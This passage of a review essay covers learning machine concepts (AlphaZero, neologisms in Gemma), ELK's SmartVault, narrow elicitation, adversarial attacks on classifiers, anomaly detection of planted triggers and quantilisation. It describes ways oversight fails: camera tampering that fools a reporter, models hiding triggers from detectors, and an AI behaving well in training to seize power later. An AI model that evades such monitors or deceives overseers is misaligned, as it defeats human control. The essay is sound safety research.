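Most candidates were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. They first tested whether AlphaZero could teach each concept to an earlier version of itself that agreed with its move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. In the examples they report, the earlier versions learned much more from the concept's positions than from random ones, and soon reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play. The second filter kept a concept only if activation patterns from AlphaZero's games could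 reconstruct its vector better than patterns from human games could. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

The human students were four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles. Each received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They solved the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's calculations for them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

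| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But with eight gains and two losses, the standard error across concepts can't be less than about 0.3, so the evidence is weaker than they report. They call the result a proof of concept. They acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, though they think such experienced players are less likely to be influenced this way. A comparison group that studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped rule this out.

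One puzzle shows what the new concepts were like. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the protection around Black's king, which let White sacrifice the queen several moves later. Chess players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but not about combining them like this. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

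An earlier account of the experiment, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), also describes a failure. The concept involved gaining space on the board instead of winning back lost material. The grandmaster found the right move in one of the first puzzles but missed a similar idea later, rejecting AlphaZero's pawn move because Black had a reply that seemed to keep the extra material. The grandmaster may have needed more examples, or the concept may have conflicted too much with what human players normally prioritize.

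The experiment suggests that people can learn some concepts in C_M \ C_H, but it can't show what share of them, because the researchers chose concepts they had already taught to another network and their students were among the best players in the world. People may also be able to learn a concept without translating it. Schut and colleagues could describe this concept only roughly, yet the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in half of the new puzzles. But chess players can check their understanding against a stronger player, while the owner of the SmartVault has no such check for a theft that nobody can detect.

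### New words for machine concepts

If a concept is learnable but awkward to describe, people could give it a name. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes inventing words, or *neologisms*, for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that machines need to learn. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that existing words may be enough to describe any concept, but the description could be too long to use easily. Without the word "house", we would have to repeat its definition every time, and could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

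A new word can also keep people from wrongly assuming that a model's concept is the same as a human one. Researchers found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept sentiment_M, with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet identified.

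Researchers created a new word, good_M, for a language model's idea of a good answer. Gemma, a model from Google, wrote several answers to each question and scored them, and the researchers trained the word on its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not good_M", Gemma refused, which fitted the low scores it often gave to refusals. The effect on scores was small, though. Gemma gave its "extremely good_M" answers an average of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for the "extremely not good_M" ones.

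In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method more thoroughly on Gemma-3-4B-IT, which has about 4 billion parameters. A language model represents each word or piece of a word by a vector. To teach the model a new word, they added one vector and left every other parameter unchanged. They put the word into requests such as "Give me a ___ answer" and adjusted its vector until the model was more likely to give answers that fit the concept than its usual answers. They used 2,100 training examples for each of seven simple concepts.

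They then asked the model what the new word meant. To check its explanation, they used *plug-in evaluation*, which means replacing the new word in a request with the explanation and seeing whether the model behaves in the same way. The results show how much of the difference between the model's usual answers and the training examples each version produced:

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
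|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A second model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, wrote the long descriptions by summarising Gemma's answers to a questionnaire about each word. Most of these descriptions worked well. The one for frequent use of "like" did not, even though the word itself worked, so a model can use a concept that it fails to describe.

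After learning a word for single-sentence answers, Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym. Asking for a "lack answer" reduced its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced Gemini-2.5-Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4, even though nobody had taught it the new word. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*, because they have the intended effect on models but people see no connection between the words and that effect.

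This is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn a model's concepts by asking it about them. Plug-in evaluation tests whether an explanation works on a model, but not whether a person who reads it will understand the concept. Some synonyms may reflect how training began. The researchers initialized the word for short answers with the vector for "accurate", and the model listed "exact", "precise" and "accurate" as synonyms. A person reading that list would have concluded that the word was about accuracy, even though it was trained on answer length. A better test would be to give people the explanation and see whether they could pick out new examples of the concept.

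People had also defined nearly all the concepts in these experiments in advance. The main exception was a word for answers to which Gemini gave a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when given the new word, but only 28% of the time when given five examples instead. This shows that a word can carry a concept from one model to another. People still knew the concept's definition, and nobody tested whether they could learn to recognise such answers themselves.

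### Finding a concept without understanding it

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask what researchers could do about concepts that have no adequate human counterpart, which they call *xeno-representations*. They first argue that short human descriptions can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible distinctions between a model's internal states. As with the possible dictionary entries for "diamond", there are 2ᴺ ways to divide N states into two groups. Even 30 units that are each on or off have about a billion possible states, so nearly all the divisions would take about a billion bits to specify.

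But most of these divisions are arbitrary, as Pierucci and colleagues accept, and a network uses very few of them. Those it does use result from a computation with a limited number of parameters. The counting argument therefore does not show whether any concept a network uses is hard to describe.

Their argument that researchers' search methods favor familiar concepts is more persuasive. Many methods start from a human category, such as deception or sentiment, and look for something in the network that matches it. Even when a method starts without categories, researchers often judge it by whether they can label what it finds. Finding mostly familiar concepts is therefore weak evidence that a network contains nothing else.

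Pierucci and colleagues propose starting from the network instead. Researchers would look for a structure that recurs in many contexts, has reproducible effects when changed, and gets vague or inconsistent labels from every description method. In one of their hypothetical examples, the structure responds to a deceptive promise, a chord sequence that avoids its expected ending, an exception that changes how people read a legal rule, and a late step that changes the result of a computer program. The label "an expectation is overturned" roughly fits all four, but the model's own concept might be more precise.

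All their examples of xeno-representations are hypothetical. Inconsistent labels might simply mean that a structure mixes several familiar concepts, or that the researchers divided the activations in an unhelpful way, as with the unstable features that Gerasimov and colleagues found. Such labels also would not show that humans cannot grasp a concept. AlphaZero's concepts were also hard to describe, yet grandmasters seem to have learned some of them.

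The proposal could still be useful for safety. Safety tests usually cover dangers that people can already name, such as deception or power-seeking. Pierucci and colleagues argue that developers should also learn to monitor and constrain structures that have known effects, even if nobody can say what the structures mean.

### Does an overseer need to understand the concept?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the best explanation depends on what people want to do with it. Monitoring or steering a model may require less precision than guaranteeing that it is safe. In some cases, an overseer may not need to understand an alien concept, as long as they know its consequences for things people care about.

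Suppose the SmartVault's predictor uses a variable K for a condition of the vault's memory chips that no engineer could describe. When a plan produces K, the predictor forecasts that the diamond will be gone within an hour in 97% of cases. The owner asks whether the diamond will still be in the room in an hour, and an honest reporter answers that it probably won't. The owner can reject the plan without understanding K, because the question uses only shared concepts and K matters only because it affects the diamond. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* similarly suggests that alien concepts would probably defeat methods that require people to trace a model's reasoning, but might matter much less to ELK.

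Suppose K leaves the diamond where it is but lets the control system approve its own plans from next month. Every answer about the diamond's position over the next hour would be reassuring. The owner could discover the danger by asking who will approve future plans, but would have to think of that question. Knowing the consequences in one case also helps little with the next. A chess player who is told that a bishop move is best can play it without understanding why, but needs the concept behind it to find similar moves in other games. Similarly, an owner who doesn't understand K can reject plans one at a time, but would struggle to write a general rule against such plans or to notice the reporter's mistakes.

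Knowing the consequences of an unfamiliar state is not enough if the state might matter for its own sake. An AI system might propose a treatment that puts people into a mental state K, unlike any that humans have experienced. Suppose the reporter truthfully answers that the patients will be healthy, keep their jobs and friends, and describe themselves as content. These answers could be the same whether K was something people would value or a loss they would refuse if they understood it. People might never find out which it was by asking more about familiar consequences.

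If K were learnable, developers could teach it to people through examples and check that they recognised new cases before asking them to judge it. If it were unwieldy, people could judge parts of it separately, but might miss a harm caused by how the parts combined. If it were ungraspable, nobody could give informed approval, and the cautious choice would be to reject the treatment.

However, rejecting every plan that involves an unfamiliar concept would go too far. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without fully understanding how they work, because patients know what it means to feel no pain and wake up afterwards. A more reasonable rule would be to reject a plan only if the unfamiliar concept describes part of the outcome, rather than just the means of reaching it. But the owner would have to rely on the reporter to tell them whether the concept describes the outcome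 or only the means.

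## What happens to oversight when only some concepts carry over?

A translation between the predictor's concepts and ours could be incomplete in several ways. The predictor and humans may each lack some of the other's concepts, or they may share a concept but apply it differently in unusual cases. The predictor's concepts may also change as it learns, so that a translation that once worked fails.

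### Asking only mundane questions

Christiano and colleagues hoped to avoid most of the problems caused by missing concepts by not asking about those concepts. In *narrow elicitation*, people ask only questions that already make sense to them and that would have an unambiguous answer for anyone who knew what was happening. They might ask whether everyone is alive, whether they ate today, or whether the camera is showing what is really in the room. The AI doesn't have to explain new ideas or settle borderline cases.

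Christiano and colleagues thought there was a good chance this would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If AI systems keep people safe and give them time to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. Borderline cases also matter less than they seem to, because if it is unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

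The reporter does have to give some information about causes, because people who look safe on camera might be a moving picture, actors trained to seem happy, or the original people with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. In each case, the scene looks normal only because someone worked to make it look that way. The reporter must distinguish these histories from the ordinary one, though it may describe an unfamiliar history as chance.

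Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says "seven" because of a tiny machine in his brain. The reporter may call this random, since people expect no further explanation. But if she asks for the capital of France and a machine makes him say "Paris", it would be false to report that he learned the answer at school.

"Alive" is a good candidate for a shared concept. Breathing, a heartbeat and conversation are each strong evidence of whether someone is alive, and a predictor needs that information to forecast what the person will do. "Happy" is a weaker candidate, as the trained actors show. "For the ordinary reason" is weaker still, because it refers to an entire chain of causes. Narrow elicitation therefore relies mostly on the concepts most likely to carry over, but its protection against deception depends on "for the ordinary reason", which may not carry over.

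These questions could guide long-term plans through a chain of delegation. I would judge only what happens to me over the next day or so, and choose which possible future version of myself to trust with later decisions. That version would choose the next, and the last one in a long chain would judge the plan. Small mistakes could add up. If each daily step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an unnoticed harmful change, the chance of at least one in 30 years would be about 67%. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already take this kind of risk, because their everyday choices affect who they become.

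Deliberate manipulation is a more serious problem, and narrow elicitation can't detect it. Suppose a brilliant marketer shows someone a ten-second advert that leads them, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips. Every mundane question about those five years would get a reassuring answer. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing this person with versions of them who saw other adverts. If nearly all of those versions think making the paperclips is a bad idea, the AI should not treat the paperclips as a good outcome.

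The comparison can also mislead. Christiano and colleagues imagine a case where people slowly lose their judgement in any atmosphere except the normal one. Averaging over many possible atmospheres would then favour the conclusions of people who had lost their judgement.

### A translation that is right 99.99% of the time

Even a shared concept can cause trouble if the model and humans apply it differently in a few cases. Suppose a search covers 1,000,000 plans, of which 10 are excellent. Another 100 are bad, but the translated concept wrongly scores them as excellent. The translation is right about 99.99% of the plans, but a planner that picks at random from the 110 top-scoring plans gets a bad one about 91% of the time.

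Improving the translation helps less than one might expect:

| Bad plans that score as excellent | Accuracy over all plans | Share of top-scoring plans that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.99% | 91% |
| 10 | 99.999% | 50% |
| 1 | 99.9999% | 9% |

Ordinary testing would probably miss the problem. If developers checked 1,000 plans at random in the 99.99% case, they would have a 90% chance of finding no mistakes. The approximate version of Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't rule out the problem either, because it limits only the average error.

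The danger depends on how many misjudged plans there are for each excellent one, and on the direction of the mistakes. A mistake that makes a good plan look bad only wastes that plan. But if the misjudged bad plans scored higher than the excellent ones, a search for the highest score would always choose a bad plan.

### Image classifiers under attack

Image classifiers provide real examples of concepts that match ours on ordinary cases but differ when someone searches for cases where they disagree with ours. In a standard test, an attacker may change each colour value in a picture by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, and people usually still see the same object. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, found that such changes reduced the accuracy of ten ordinary classifiers voting together to about 0% on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories.

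To address this, they trained on four copies of each picture, from 32 × 32 pixels down to 4 × 4, with added noise and small shifts. They then combined predictions from different layers and training runs so that one overconfident prediction would not dominate.

The improvement looked large until other researchers tried a stronger attack. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the method's randomness and its way of combining predictions had hidden the most effective changes from the standard attacks. They designed their changes against a simplified version of the classifier, averaged over many random draws, and then used the resulting pictures against the original:

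| Classifier and attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions only, standard attacks | 41% | 25% |
| Best combination without extra training on attacks, standard attacks | 72% | 48% |
| Public version, no attack | 89% | 64% |
| Public version, standard attacks | 62% | 48% |
| Public version, stronger attack | 11% | 14% |

In an earlier version of their report, Zhang and colleagues put the accuracy near zero, but a bug had allowed changes up to 20 times the limit. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) identified the bug and reported a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger classifier. The method therefore narrowed the gap, but by much less than the first results suggested.

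Some of the remaining mistakes make sense to people. Fort showed a lecture audience two altered pictures and a short list of categories, and most people chose the same wrong labels as the classifier, calling a house a road and the sea a mountain. But Zhang and colleagues also found changes that caused errors and had no visible meaning. A few understandable mistakes are therefore weak evidence that a model's concept has the same boundaries as ours.

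A search over plans differs from these attacks because nobody is trying to fool the predictor, and a plan can't adjust every pixel independently. But the search still selects for any mistake that raises a plan's score. The same classifier scored 62% under one attack and 11% under another, so developers learn little from testing a translation unless their search for mistakes is about as strong as the planner's search. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* raises the same worry about an AI's concept of "good", which might match ours in most situations but fail under strong optimisation.

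### When the model's concepts change

If developers keep training the predictor, a reporter that reads its variables may stop working. De Blanc's agents face a similar problem with their goals. His solution was to look for a map φ from the states of the new model to the states of the old one, and use it to carry the goal over. If U(o) is the value of an old state o, the value of a new state s is

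U′(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the old states, and φ(o | s) is the probability that s corresponds to o.

De Blanc found φ together with a second map in the opposite direction, adjusting both until each model could simulate the other. Translating a state into the other model, taking an action there and translating the result back should give nearly the same probabilities as taking the action in the original model. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings. He measured the mismatches with KL divergence and reduced them step by step from random starting points.

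In his example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The best map from ten runs matched the new places to the old ones like this:

| New place | Old place |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
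| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The goal carries over sensibly, because only the new right-hand end gets full value. But if the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left, the new second place would be worth 1 and the middle place about 0.5. The 0.5 comes from the symmetry of the corridor and has no basis in the original goal.

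De Blanc's method also involves other choices that could affect the answer, such as how much weight to give sensor readings. The search found several solutions that no small change would improve, so the result can depend on the starting point. The method covers only models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large ones.

A change of concepts can also reveal a distinction that the old goal didn't account for. Suppose someone wanted a diamond before anyone could make one in a laboratory. Even with a better model of chemistry, we wouldn't know whether a laboratory diamond would satisfy them, because they might care about the crystal's structure or about how it formed.

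One later suggestion is to let an agent improve its model of the world but always judge outcomes in its original concepts. This keeps the wording of the goal the same, but the agent still needs a map like φ to translate its new predictions into the old concepts. Another suggestion is to let the agent use its improved concepts but require it to ask people whenever the old and new concepts would lead it to take very different actions. This could work for the laboratory diamond, but not for a difference that people can't understand or that the agent fails to notice.

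Christiano and colleagues suggest asking about an object's history when its category is unclear. For example, people could ask an AI for a strawberry picked from a plant that grew from another strawberry's seed, and trace the plants back to one that existed before the AI did anything unusual. They then wouldn't have to decide whether a strawberry the AI built from scratch counts as one, or define a strawberry atom by atom. However, this test would reject a good strawberry with an unusual history.

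### Declining to answer

If developers don't trust the translation everywhere, the reporter could decline to answer in situations unlike those where they have tested it, and the owner could reject any plan the reporter declines to answer about. This would prevent many mistakes at the edges of concepts, though the owner would also reject some good plans. But it would prevent those mistakes only if the reporter could recognise the edges, which Flint doubted it could do without knowledge of human values.

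Abstention has to be very accurate to help much in the plan-selection example. Suppose the reporter abstains on 90 of the 100 misjudged plans and 3 of the 10 excellent ones. That leaves 10 bad plans and 7 excellent ones, so 59% of the remaining top scorers are bad. To bring that share below 10%, the reporter would have to abstain on all 100 misjudged plans.

A search could also find plans that only look familiar. Fort and Lakshminarayanan note that methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs can be reliable on ordinary data and still fail against targeted attacks. Abstention also doesn't help when a human simulator confidently answers "safe" because the footage looks ordinary, or when nobody thought to ask about a particular harm.

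### Flagging unusual reasons

Another fallback, *mechanistic anomaly detection*, is to look for unusual reasons behind a prediction, even when the situation looks familiar. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies this to the vault. Developers would collect cases where the diamond appears safe because it really is safe, and look for an explanation of how the predictor's computation produces that appearance. If a new plan leads to the same footage but the explanation no longer applies, they would reject the plan, without needing to translate the new reason into human terms.

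The hard part is deciding which reasons are normal. ARC proposes a cautious rule for this. Suppose the diamond appears safe in the training cases for three reasons:

| Reason | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody tried to steal it | 98% |
| The vault stopped a robber | 1.95% |
| Someone tampered with the camera unnoticed | 0.05% |

The developers don't know which reasons are bad, but they are confident that bad ones account for at most 0.1% of cases. Any set of reasons that covers at least 99.9% of cases might therefore be the complete set of good ones. The developers reject a plan if at least one such set fails to explain why the diamond appears safe. The first two reasons cover 99.95% of cases, so a plan that relies on tampering is rejected. Without the vault's defence, the remaining reasons cover only 98.05%, so every set that reaches 99.9% must include it, and a plan that stops a robber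 passes.

If the vault had stopped robbers in only 0.04% of the training cases, the rule would reject that defence too. A new and clever defence would look as suspicious as tampering. But if tampering caused 0.2% of the cases, the rule would accept it as normal.

To avoid rejecting new defences, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggests using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Both give normal readings in an honest plan, however unusual, because the diamond is safe, and in a tampering plan because someone faked both readings. Developers would check whether the sensors agree because of the same underlying fact as in training. This requires a precise account of what counts as an explanation, which ARC didn't yet have.

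A related idea is to remove parts of a plan and see what the predictor forecasts. Half of a tampering plan might leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty case, while half of an honest plan would usually just fail to protect the diamond. But an honest plan that stops a robber from tampering with the cameras could also produce contradictory pictures if half of it were removed.

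Anomaly detection may also miss an AI system that behaves well during training in order to gain power later. When it turns against its developers, it may be acting for the same reason it behaved well earlier.

### How well do anomaly detectors work?

Early results on "quirky" language models, which answer wrongly when "Bob" appears in the prompt, were promising. Mallen and Belrose (2023) reported a detection AUROC of 94%, meaning the detector had a 94% chance of rating a random anomalous case as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing would score 50%.

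In a harder version of the test, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used many different names, so that detectors couldn't succeed just by noticing "Bob". They trained the detectors on easy questions with correct answers and tested them on difficult ones with new names. The average scores varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
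|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 89% | 92% |
| Addition | 86% | 93% |
| City populations | 91% | 49% |
| Whether a text is positive or negative | 49% | 53% |

The best detectors were nearly perfect on arithmetic, but none worked well across all tasks and models. Some of the low scores may have other causes, such as an unintended imbalance in the population questions, where the correct answers were mostly "true" for the easy questions and mostly "false" for the hard ones.

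A newer method is much better at detecting hidden triggers that researchers plant in models. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how much each change affects its predictions. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, the effects should rise and fall together. An input is suspicious if its effects don't match those of any trusted example. The method scored at least 98% for several kinds of trigger in language models, including models trained to hide the trigger from detectors that inspect activations.

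A planted trigger may be easier to detect than tampering in the vault. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden trigger has to use parts of the model that hardly affect its normal behaviour. But a predictor might forecast tampering with the same knowledge of cameras, arms and robbers it always uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that developers would need to know what counts as a separate mechanism in a network, while current feature dictionaries show only which features are active.

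Even a detector with a score of 98% would leave many bad plans in the earlier example. With typical bell-shaped scores, it could catch about 93% of the bad plans while wrongly rejecting 7% of the excellent ones. About 7 bad plans and 9 excellent ones would remain, so 44% of the remaining top-scoring plans would be bad. If the planner then searched for more plans that passed the detector, it would tend to find bad plans that the detector misses.

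### Searching less hard

A planner could also use *quantilisation*, which means picking at random from the highest-scoring plans, such as the top 1%, instead of choosing the top one. In the example, the top 1% contains 10,000 plans, including the 100 misjudged ones, so the chance of choosing a misjudged plan falls from 91% to 1%.

The same limit holds no matter which plans are misjudged, because choosing from the top 1% can make any kind of plan at most 100 times as likely as it was before the search. If misjudged plans make up 0.01% of the original list, the planner chooses one at most 1% of the time, even if they all have the highest scores.

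This protection greatly reduces performance, because the planner has only a 0.1% chance of choosing an excellent plan. The risk also adds up, and after 100 independent choices the planner would have about a 63% chance of having chosen at least one misjudged plan.

The Alignment Research Center briefly mentions a more selective restriction, under which the mix of reasons why the AI's proposed plans succeed would have to roughly match the normal mix. If plans rarely succeed through tampering normally, tampering would have to stay rare among the proposed plans. But this requires the AI to identify why each plan succeeds, which is also the hard part of anomaly detection.

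Limiting the search protects against harms that are rare among ordinary plans. But if half the plans on the original list caused slow damage that people had no concept for, a planner choosing from the top 1% could cause that damage at least half the time without anyone noticing.
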